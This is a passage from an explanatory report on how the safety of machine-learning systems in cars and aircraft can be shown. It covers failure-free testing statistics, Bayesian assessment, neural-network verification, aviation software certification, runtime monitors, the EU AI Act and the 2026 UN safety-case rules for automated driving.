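The trials also have to be independent. A car that records ten images a second collects 36,000 in an hour, but if it misreads a bus in one image, it will probably misread the same bus in the next, so the images amount to far fewer than 36,000 independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that successive miles are independent and finds that an assessor needs more testing when failures come one after another than when the same number are spread out.

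Somebody also has to recognise each failure, which can be difficult. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and that the reconstruction depends on a model.

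They also found that less detailed records can make a system look safer. Suppose two cautious assessors hold the same beliefs about such a monitor, and it then fails once. An assessor whose log records only that a failure occurred can regain 95% confidence after enough further decisions without a failure, but one whose log shows that it was a false alarm may never do so. This is because their shared beliefs allow that a good enough monitor would never raise false alarms, in which case a single one shows that this monitor is not good enough.

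### What an update does to the evidence

The formula also assumes that the system does not change. On a strict reading, miles driven by an old version of the software don't count towards a new one. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving without pause covers about 18 million miles a month, so if the company updates the software every month, no version reaches 275 million. Littlewood and Strigini apply this even to small repairs, because a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. They see no way to rule that out except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

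Discarding all the earlier evidence seems wasteful when most of the system is unchanged. Bayesian statistics can preserve some of it. An assessor starts with a degree of belief that the system is safe, called a prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can defend one in such detail. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, then calculates with whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

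Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, a car that falls short of this is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. The distance the car must drive without a death is ln(2.1), or about 0.75, divided by the difference between the two death rates per mile, which comes to 69 million miles. If the assessor is only 10% sure at the start, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

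A strong prior therefore saves about 200 million miles of driving, but a company has to justify it. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for one possible justification, a record of past success. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90%, a company would need eight earlier systems, each already shown to be 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues hope to justify the prior in other ways, for example with a simple backup system that stops the car when the main software goes wrong. The backup would use no machine learning, so engineers could check it by ordinary means. That seems more promising, but it only helps with dangers that the backup can detect.

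The method can also require far more miles of driving than the classical one. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim that autonomous vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers takes 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in the classical calculation.

For an update, the assessor also assumes, with some degree of confidence, that the new version is no more dangerous than the old. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than a brand-new car would need under the original assumptions, because those included a 90% belief that the car met a very ambitious goal, whereas the update has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than its predecessor.

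Even small doubts about an update therefore matter, and an ordinary comparison test may not remove them. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) distinguishes between failing to detect harm and having evidence that there is none. In its example, an update is 0.20 worse than the old model on a score, the company tolerates a loss of up to 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. If the company releases the update unless the test clearly shows harm, it will release it 56% of the time. If it releases the update only when the test shows that any loss is within the tolerance, it will release it less than 0.1% of the time.

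### Proving a property of a network

A test covers the inputs that somebody tried, whereas a proof can cover every input in a range. Researchers have used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as the standard example. A prototype uses small neural networks to score each possible manoeuvre, based on numbers such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the network never advises flying straight on when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The engineer first writes the situation as ranges of inputs, such as a distance below some value and an angle near zero, and then writes the network as equations. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. The engineer then adds the *opposite* of the desired property,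 that "fly straight on" gets the best score, and uses a program called a solver to check whether any numbers satisfy all these conditions at once. If the solver finds some, they describe an encounter in which the network gives the dangerous advice. If it establishes that none exist, the property holds for every encounter within those ranges.

The sums are easy for a solver because they are linear equations. The difficulty is that each neuron passes on its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, which gives two cases per neuron. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids checking most of them. It first solves the linear equations while letting some neurons' values violate the rule, then corrects the violations one at a time. It considers both cases for a neuron only when the corrections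 do not work. Often it can rule out one case. For example, if the allowed inputs can only give a neuron a sum between 0.2 and 3, that neuron always passes on its sum. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods, and its developers used it to prove safety properties of the ACAS Xu prototype.

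The size of network these methods can handle depends on the property being proved and on how widely the inputs may vary. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the limit for exact proof at a few thousand neurons, which is fair for solvers like Reluplex on hard questions. Newer tools calculate a range of possible values for every neuron, and can prove some properties of image networks with millions of parameters, usually for very small changes to one picture. Large language models are thousands of times bigger than those networks. Researchers are still developing the tools. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, a common type for images, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest that compares the tools' speed and scalability on the same hardware.

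One of Littlewood and Strigini's two objections to relying on proofs was that a proof can contain mistakes, including mistakes made by the software that produced it. Some tools now address this by writing out their reasoning so that a separate program can check it. These proofs can be very long, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a way to shorten them by 37% to 82%. This makes checking faster, though the tool has to do 7% to 20% more work.

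Their other objection was that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong. This is still the main limitation. The proof about ACAS Xu starts from the numbers for distance and angle, so it gives no protection against sensor errors. The problem is worse for a camera, because nobody can write inequalities that define which images contain a pedestrian. Engineers can instead prove that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels of a given image change slightly. This is useful, but it does not show that the original answer was right or that the network would recognise the next pedestrian.

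### Sampling against a published limit

Levy and Perl complain that laws such as the European AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without giving a number for acceptable risk or a method for checking it. They propose a two-stage certificate that would give regulators something between an exact proof and an unstructured test. In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of input variation, such as the amount of glare or sensor noise that a camera must tolerate. They regard the choice of probability as a political decision, like setting a speed limit. In the second stage, the developer or an independent body takes samples to test whether the system stays within the limit. The tester needs to see only the system's outputs, so a company can keep its model secret, and the tester can repeat the procedure after an update.

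*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) describes a sampling method of the same name. The tester takes one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many copies, each randomly altered within the permitted range. For each copy, the tester records the network's highest confidence in any *wrong* answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can use their average and spread to calculate how likely confidence in a wrong answer is to cross the failure threshold. If they do not, a mathematical transformation sometimes makes them fit.

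*gRoMA* (2023) extends RoMA from a single picture to a whole category. It applies RoMA to a random sample of inputs from the category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages, to bound how far this average is likely to be from the true figure.

Levy and Perl cite two checks of RoMA against exact answers. On the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1% of the exact probability and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For slightly larger networks, the exact method had not finished after 24 hours. In the other check, on text with random typing errors, the scores did not follow a normal distribution, but RoMA's estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were still close to the true values of 94.61% and 93.84%.

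These are good results for estimating a probability of around 94%, but they are little help in estimating one of one in a billion, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times larger than that. The assumption of a bell curve also matters far more for rare failures. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, whereas a sample of 1,000 altered pictures reaches only about three, so everything beyond that is extrapolated from the shape of the curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the sample could miss a narrow region of dangerous inputs, so that an unsafe system is certified. They also say that if the scores are not normally distributed, the formal guarantee fails, and the tester must either choose a narrower range of variation or fall back on exact counting.

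Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. The case study describes how a test would go but includes no measurements, and they leave certification of a real system to future work.

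Levy and Perl say that a developer can work out the required sample size in advance, but they do not give the figure. By Hoeffding's inequality, bounding a rate to within *t* with confidence 1 − *a* requires ln(1/*a*) / (2*t*²) samples. At 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, this comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take a computer processing a million pictures a second about 73,000 years.

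Much of this computation comes from the choice of inequality. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the fact that failures are rare, so the number of samples it requires grows with the square of the precision. Counting trials without a failure would require only ln(100) × 10⁹, or 4.6 billion, trials, which the same computer could process in 77 minutes. But each trial would have to be a new, independent example of the road conditions in which the brake will be used. Someone would have to collect 4.6 billion different street scenes, which takes far more work than having a computer add noise to a picture.

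The proposal has two other problems that unlimited samples would not solve. The limit is set per hour, but the test measures failures per picture. At ten pictures a second, one failure in a billion hours corresponds to about one in 36 trillion pictures, if every misread picture counts as a failure. A braking system can often recover from one misread picture, so the right conversion depends on the rest of the car. More seriously, the procedure starts only from pictures that the network already classifies correctly. A pedestrian whom the network misses in clear conditions is left out of the calculation, so a network that is very resistant to glare could be certified even if it misses people in dark coats.

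Testing against looser limits takes far fewer pictures. Estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point at 99% confidence takes about 23,000, even with Hoeffding's inequality. A regulator could use this kind of sampling for products where an error rate of a few per cent is acceptable, provided the tester also counted the pictures the network got wrong before anyone altered them.

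## Certifying how an AI system was built

No practical test can show that software meets aviation's one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failure conditions, so aviation regulators also examine how the manufacturer developed the software. Software fails because of mistakes in specifying or writing it, not because it wears out, so a process that catches more mistakes should leave fewer failures.

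The worst effect a software error could have determines how strict the development process must be. Regulators do not convert the quality of that process into a failure rate.

### What DO-178C checks

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual way to satisfy regulators about aircraft software. Its levels run from E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, to A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe. A Level D program must meet 26 objectives and a Level A program 71. Someone other than the author must check 30 of those 71.

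Many of the objectives concern *traceability*. Suppose the software must let an aircraft's thrust reversers open only on the ground. Engineers break this down into detailed requirements, for example that the wheels must be carrying weight and spinning. Each detailed requirement needs code that implements it and a test that checks it. The manufacturer must justify or remove any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

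*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Because the tests come from the requirements, a line that never runs means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no requirement. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For the thrust reversers, this takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with just one of them false. A decision with ten such conditions needs only 11 tests, although there are 1,024 possible combinations.

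### Why the checks fail for a trained network

The program that runs a neural network is short, because it repeats the same arithmetic for every layer. Processing a single photograph of a runway will execute every line. It will also take both branches of the program's main decision, whether to replace a sum with zero, because some sums will be positive and others negative. The tester therefore reaches full code coverage with one picture but learns almost nothing, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights.

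Traceability fails for the same reason. An engineer can trace the multiplication to a requirement to multiply, but cannot say which requirement the 40,000th weight serves. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned industry standard, says that the machine develops the low-level design, which people can neither understand directly nor trace to the system's purpose.

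The training images partly replace the detailed requirements used in ordinary software. If none of them shows snow, the network has no specification for snow, and reading the code will not reveal the gap. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) compared machine learning with the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware, and concluded that they do not apply directly.

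### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with *learning assurance*, which extends the scrutiny to the data and the training. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops camera-based flight systems, draws learning assurance as a W, with a second dip in the middle for preparing data, training the model and verifying what it has learned.

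One of EASA's worked examples is a camera system that guides an aircraft to land. The company first defines the operating domain, which might be paved runways in daylight, seen from no more than three kilometres away. It must also set limits for things that matter only to a camera, such as the angle of the sun. All the later steps depend on this definition, because a picture taken outside the domain doesn't show how the system performs inside it.

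Engineers next set requirements for the data, such as which airports to photograph and how precisely to mark the runway's corners. The pictures should cover the whole domain and reflect how often the aircraft will meet each condition. Full coverage is difficult because, for example, ten conditions with five settings each make almost 10 million combinations. Engineers therefore have to argue that many combinations do not need separate pictures, and that argument may be wrong. They also keep some pictures back for the final test. These should come from different flights than the other pictures, because consecutive frames of one video are nearly identical.

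During training, the engineers record the network's design, settings and software versions so that others can repeat the work. They also try to make the network flexible enough to learn the task but not so flexible that it memorises its examples.

They then have to show that the network *generalises*, meaning that it performs adequately on pictures it has never seen. EASA called this the main challenge, Aviation Today (2021) reported. Learning theory has formulas for how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. But the classical formulas depend on the model's complexity, and for a network with far more weights than training pictures, they typically give a maximum error rate above 100%, which is uninformative.

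Testing the network on the pictures kept back gives a more useful bound on its error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, at 99% confidence, the true error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one after 10,000 independent pictures, and at most 0.15 points above it after a million. Even the smaller margin is far larger than one in 10 million. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a research project, MLEAP, that assessed methods for checking how well models generalise, how representative their data is and how robust they are.

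A company may train a neural network on large computers and then convert it to less precise arithmetic so that it can run on a small chip aboard the aircraft. Rounding can change the network's outputs, so engineers verify the converted model again and then test the complete system against its original requirements. Once the system is in service, its operator is expected to watch for drift and unexpected behaviour.

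### Rules still in draft

EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into levels according to how people work with them. Level 0 systems automate information handling that has no link to decisions. Level 1 systems help a person gather information or make decisions, such as a runway finder that only draws an outline on the pilot's display. Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, which would probably include a runway finder that steered the aircraft while the pilot supervised. Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

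EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and machine learning from labelled examples and from unlabelled data. Rules for systems that learn by trial and error, and for generative AI such as language models, are to follow. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

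The November proposal is generic, and a second is meant to fit it into the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled the second for the first quarter of 2026. It was not on EASA's public list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, at the end of May, and Ryan still described it as forthcoming in September. EASA plans to adopt the generic specifications in 2027. The second proposal will take more steps because the European Commission has to amend binding regulations.

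Companies do not have to wait for all this, because EASA can refer to its 2024 concept paper, which sets out the learning assurance objectives, in individual certification projects. EASA describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and Luettig and colleagues complain that it contains little about how to meet its objectives. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the next edition, which adds Level 3 and learning by trial and error.

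The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has worked on AI since 2019. Its main document, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that closed in April 2025. The committee then aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

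As of August 2025, the draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also went no higher than Level C, the level for software whose errors can have "major" effects at worst, so engineers could not use it for learned components that need Level A or B.

The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), prefers to gain experience on individual projects before writing guidance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report on research from 2021 to 2024, finds that it is still uncertain how to certify airborne AI systems with confidence.

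### A simple monitor for a learned component

Engineers can sometimes avoid trusting the network. In *runtime assurance*, a small conventional program monitors the aircraft and switches control to a simple backup before the learned component can take the aircraft outside safe limits. Engineers can verify the monitor, the switch and the backup under DO-178C, and they do not have to prove anything about the network because the design allows for any output it might produce.

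Suppose a network uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The monitor uses satellite positioning to measure how far the wheels are from the edge of the pavement, and the backup applies the brakes. The monitor has to act while there is still room to stop, so it needs a margin of

*m* = *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *e*

where *v* is the fastest the aircraft could drift sideways, *t*₁ is the monitor's reaction time, *t*₂ is the time needed to stop and *e* is the largest error in the measured position. If the aircraft drifts at up to 0.5 metres per second, the monitor reacts in half a second, stopping takes 5.5 seconds and the position may be wrong by a metre, the margin is 4 metres. As long as those four figures are right and the brakes work, the aircraft will stay on the pavement whatever the network does. More cautious figures make the margin wider, but then the aircraft will also brake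 more often when nothing is wrong.

A monitor also lets the network fail more often than the system as a whole is allowed to. If the network strays towards the edge once in 1,000 hours and the monitor fails on one such occasion in a million, the aircraft leaves the pavement once in a billion hours. About 3,000 hours of testing without straying could support the first figure. The second is harder to support because, although engineers can calculate how often the monitor's hardware will break, they still rely on the development process to guard against mistakes in its software. Runtime assurance therefore requires that process for a small program, where DO-178C's checks work, instead of for a large network. The calculation fails if one fault, such as a loss of power, can disable both the network and the monitor.

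This may make the Level C ceiling less restrictive than it looks. Aviation system design guidance can allow two independent components to guard against a catastrophe together, one developed to Level A and the other to Level C. In principle, the network could be the Level C component and the monitor the Level A one.

However, a monitor only protects against dangers it can measure. It can look up the edge of a taxiway on a map, but not a mechanic walking across it. To detect the mechanic, the monitor might need to recognise people in camera images, and engineers would again have to verify a neural network. The system also needs something safe to switch to, and stopping is only an option while the aircraft is on the ground.

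### The AI Act's requirements

The European AI Act requires similar evidence from makers of high-risk systems. The Act applies to aircraft only indirectly, so EASA wrote its November proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains most of these requirements.

Article 9 requires the maker to manage risk throughout the system's life. The maker must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds defined beforehand. The Act lets the maker set these thresholds, whereas in aviation the regulator sets the limits.

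Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting where people will use the system. A mammography tool tested on images from only one model of scanner would probably fail this requirement if its maker sold it to hospitals that use a different model.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Article 17 requires a documented quality management system, with procedures for design, testing and handling data and a clear account of who is responsible for what. Article 17 is the closest of the four articles to aviation's approach, but it has nothing like DO-178C's coverage measures for judging when testing is complete.

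Most makers of stand-alone systems may assess the systems themselves. They check their quality system and technical documents, then sign a declaration of conformity. Makers of biometric systems, which include remote facial recognition, may do this only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the quality system and the documents. AI in a medical device goes through the device's existing assessment, which often already involves a notified body.

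Much of the detail is supposed to come from *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standards bodies missed their original deadlines. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025, when they hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Until a standard on accuracy exists, each maker has to decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" and defend that decision.

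Those delays led the EU to postpone the requirements, from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amending regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported. The European Parliament's official timeline, updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act is due to take full effect. The Commission had first proposed making the start date depend on whether the standards were ready, but Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, notes that the final text sets fixed dates. So the requirements will apply even if the standards are late again.

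### Whether a good process makes a safe product

Critics of process certification object that it makes no testable claim about a system's behaviour. Recording the results of enough landings could disprove a manufacturer's claim that its software fails on fewer than one in 1,000. But if the manufacturer claims only that it followed the process, an accident does not disprove the claim, and an accident-free record does not show that the process helped.

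Aviation has a partial answer, because DO-178C requires tests as well as paperwork. Each requirement specifies how the software should behave, and a failed test can block certification. Luettig and colleagues credit rigorous certification with keeping flying among the safest ways to travel for decades.

The safety record of airliners is real, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the software process. Pilot training, maintenance, backup systems and accident investigation also contribute, and there is no comparable fleet of airliners built without the process. Luettig and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial aircraft contained no AI, so the record also provides very little evidence about learned components.

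The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, show a limit of the process even for ordinary software. A flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings, and 346 people died. The software met its requirements, but those requirements were flawed, as was Boeing's safety assessment, which had not rated an unwanted activation as catastrophic. DO-178C works best at ensuring that code matches its requirements. With a learned system, the hard part is usually writing adequate requirements, so aviation's success with conventional software is weaker evidence than it appears that the same process would work for learned systems.

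Luettig and colleagues' own trial supports this. They built a small system, ADIMA, that measures the current and voltage of a device plugged into an aircraft's lighting circuit and uses neural networks to identify it. Confusing two colours of light is harmless, but mistaking another device for a light could start a fire. The team followed EASA's development process and met its key objectives, though many others did not apply because they concern how people work with AI. They then examined ADIMA using the Overarching Properties, a framework developed with NASA and the FAA. Under this framework, the developer must argue that the intended behaviour is right, that the system carries it out, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The team found several reasons to doubt the machine learning that ADIMA relied on. ADIMA is only one research system, but the trial shows that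 a developer can meet key process objectives and still have serious doubts to resolve.

Process records are more useful for supporting other evidence. Suppose a company reports that its network recognised 99% of runways in a final test. The figure means little if some of the test pictures were also in the training data, or if the company tested one version and installed another. An inspector can rule out these mistakes only if the company kept good records, though the records cannot show that the product is safe.

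The objection applies more strongly to the AI Act than to aviation, because most makers of stand-alone systems will choose their own thresholds and then assess themselves. But others can check the accuracy figure that Article 15 requires in the instructions. A hospital, for example, can compare a mammography tool's stated accuracy with the results for its own patients, regardless of the quality of the maker's paperwork.

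## The safety case: an argument that the risk is acceptable

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence may include test results, proofs about a few components and good development records, but the manufacturer still has to explain why, together, they show that the product is safe enough. British regulators have relied on safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms for decades. In June 2026, a United Nations forum made them the core of the first global rules for automated driving.

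### A small safety case

A safety case starts with a *claim*, a statement about the system that somebody could dispute. The *evidence* is whatever the company has measured, recorded or proved, and the *argument* is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim. The argument also depends on *assumptions*, which the company has not shown to be true.

A safety claim about a driverless car should concern harm to other people rather than how well the car does its job. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, illustrates the difference with a lane change. Getting into the correct lane before a turn is a functional requirement. The related safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user brake, speed up or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared.

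The company therefore makes its claim more specific. On city streets at night, at up to 50 km/h, the car stops before it reaches anyone who starts to cross at least 30 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the car travels 13.9 metres each second. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 23 metres

The company then divides the claim into four smaller ones:

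| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the pedestrian from at least 30 metres away | 3,000 night trials on a test track, with no late detection | The dummies look and move enough like real pedestrians |
| It predicts that the person will cross its path | Recordings of real crossings, compared with the software's predictions | The recordings include people who cross away from marked crossings |
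| It stops within 23 metres | Brake tests at 50 km/h | The road is dry |
| Cars in service run the software that the company tested | Release records | Nothing alters the software after release |

If all four are true, the car stops with about 7 metres to spare.

### How a reviewer could attack it

A reviewer might first question the assumption that the road is dry. If rain reduces the car's deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows to 31 metres and the car no longer stops in time. The company would have to limit its claim to dry roads or make the car drive more slowly in the rain.

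The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Under the formula for failure-free trials, 3,000 trials give 95% confidence only that the car detects pedestrians late at most once in 1,000 crossings. If the fleet meets a million such pedestrians a year, there could be 1,000 late detections at that rate. Many of those people would escape injury, because the car might still slow down or they might step back, but the company would need evidence for that too.

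The first smaller claim can be true while the second is false. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had picked her up more than five seconds before the impact. Federal investigators found that the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

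The hardest weakness to spot is something the company left out. The claim covers only people at least 30 metres away, but a person who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead is in serious danger. Even if every line of the table is correct, the car could still be dangerous on a street full of parked vans.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is meant to make such omissions less likely. It requires a safety case and lists many topics for it to cover. The developer must address each topic or explain why it does not apply. The standard does not set a pass mark for the car's driving.

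### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two closely matching texts on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that use type approval, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China.

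Both cover automated driving systems, including those that need a person ready to take over when asked. Driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, stays under other rules.

Under the general standard, the system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The more specific requirements are also qualitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January draft, quotes a rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The system must also respond to relevant objects and events and, if it cannot avoid a collision, try to make it less severe.

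The manufacturer has to show all this in a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible. Regulators can ask for demonstrations or more tests. In the draft, each country could choose whether to run its own confirmatory tests.

The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning the organisation, duties and procedures it uses to find and reduce risk during development, production and use. The system extends to suppliers. Sidley describes periodic independent audits, both internal and external. For the car in the example, an audit might check who decides that a software update needs new night trials, and whether anyone can stop a release.

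The rules are based on the assumption that cars do not change their own behaviour by learning while they drive. Sandhu and colleagues treat this as a prohibition. If cars did learn this way, the fourth line of the table would no longer hold, because each car would gradually become a different system from the one the company tested. A company can presumably still collect data from its fleet, train a new version and release it as an update.

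After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report certain events. Sandhu and colleagues list the reportable events as collisions, driving outside the operating domain, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. An emergency manoeuvre can end without harm, so these reports should include some near misses that fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

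The January draft based its thresholds partly on whether anyone needed medical attention and whether the vehicle had to be towed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, objected that "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that the towing criterion could include a car with only a damaged sensor.

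Every vehicle must also record safety-relevant data. It must be possible to switch off a vehicle's automated driving remotely, and it must then stay off until an authorised person restores it.

### A driver who is competent and careful

The comparison with a human driver sounds straightforward, but the result depends on which driver the company imagines.

If the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the automated car, doing 50 km/h and reacting in half a second, would hit them at about 35 km/h. A human driver at the same speed who took a second to react would hit them at about 48 km/h, so the car looks safer. But a careful driver might have slowed to 30 km/h because of the parked vans and, even taking a second to react, would have stopped in about 14 metres, before reaching the pedestrian. A company that compares only reaction times could therefore pass its car, while one that also considers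 how a careful driver approaches the hazard would fail it.

UN experts have been writing guidance on questions like this. A proposed passage, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the human driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They could compare the system with a reference driver, as in the example, or assess whether it behaves as a competent and careful driver would. The passage does not treat either approach as better. Under the proposal, companies that use statistics about real drivers should choose and interpret them appropriately, which matters because an average driver is sometimes tired or drunk.

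### Legal force

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026) gives parties to the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month, but that is too early for Regulation 185.

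The regulation will not bind countries that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it from the start. Countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in Japan could be sold in Germany without a second approval. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) predicts that the EU will soon add the regulation to its own type-approval rules.

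Global Technical Regulation 26 does not bind manufacturers in a country until that country writes it into domestic law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory should begin a process to incorporate some or all of the regulation, and should notify WP.29 in writing if it decides it cannot.

Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text, partly because federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, lists safety cases and safety management systems as possible chapters. Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

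Electric Autonomy's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Canada intends to base a domestic safety standard on the global text. Canada has already asked the public whether the rules miss risks such as winter highway driving. China's delegate told the UN working group in January that her country's regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

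The texts will also change. The European Commission has proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. This could cover incidents like the one in which an overloaded phone network stranded robotaxis. The working group expects to finish drafting its second phase of amendments by January 2029.

### Why the drafters did not rely on pass/fail tests

In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

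One reason is that nobody has agreed on the right tests. NHTSA has acknowledged, in a passage the Alliance quotes, that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards do not yet exist. A regulator could require a car to stop for a dummy on a track, but a car that passed could still fail to recognise a woman with a bicycle. A company could also train its software on the published test until it passed, without improving it much in other situations.

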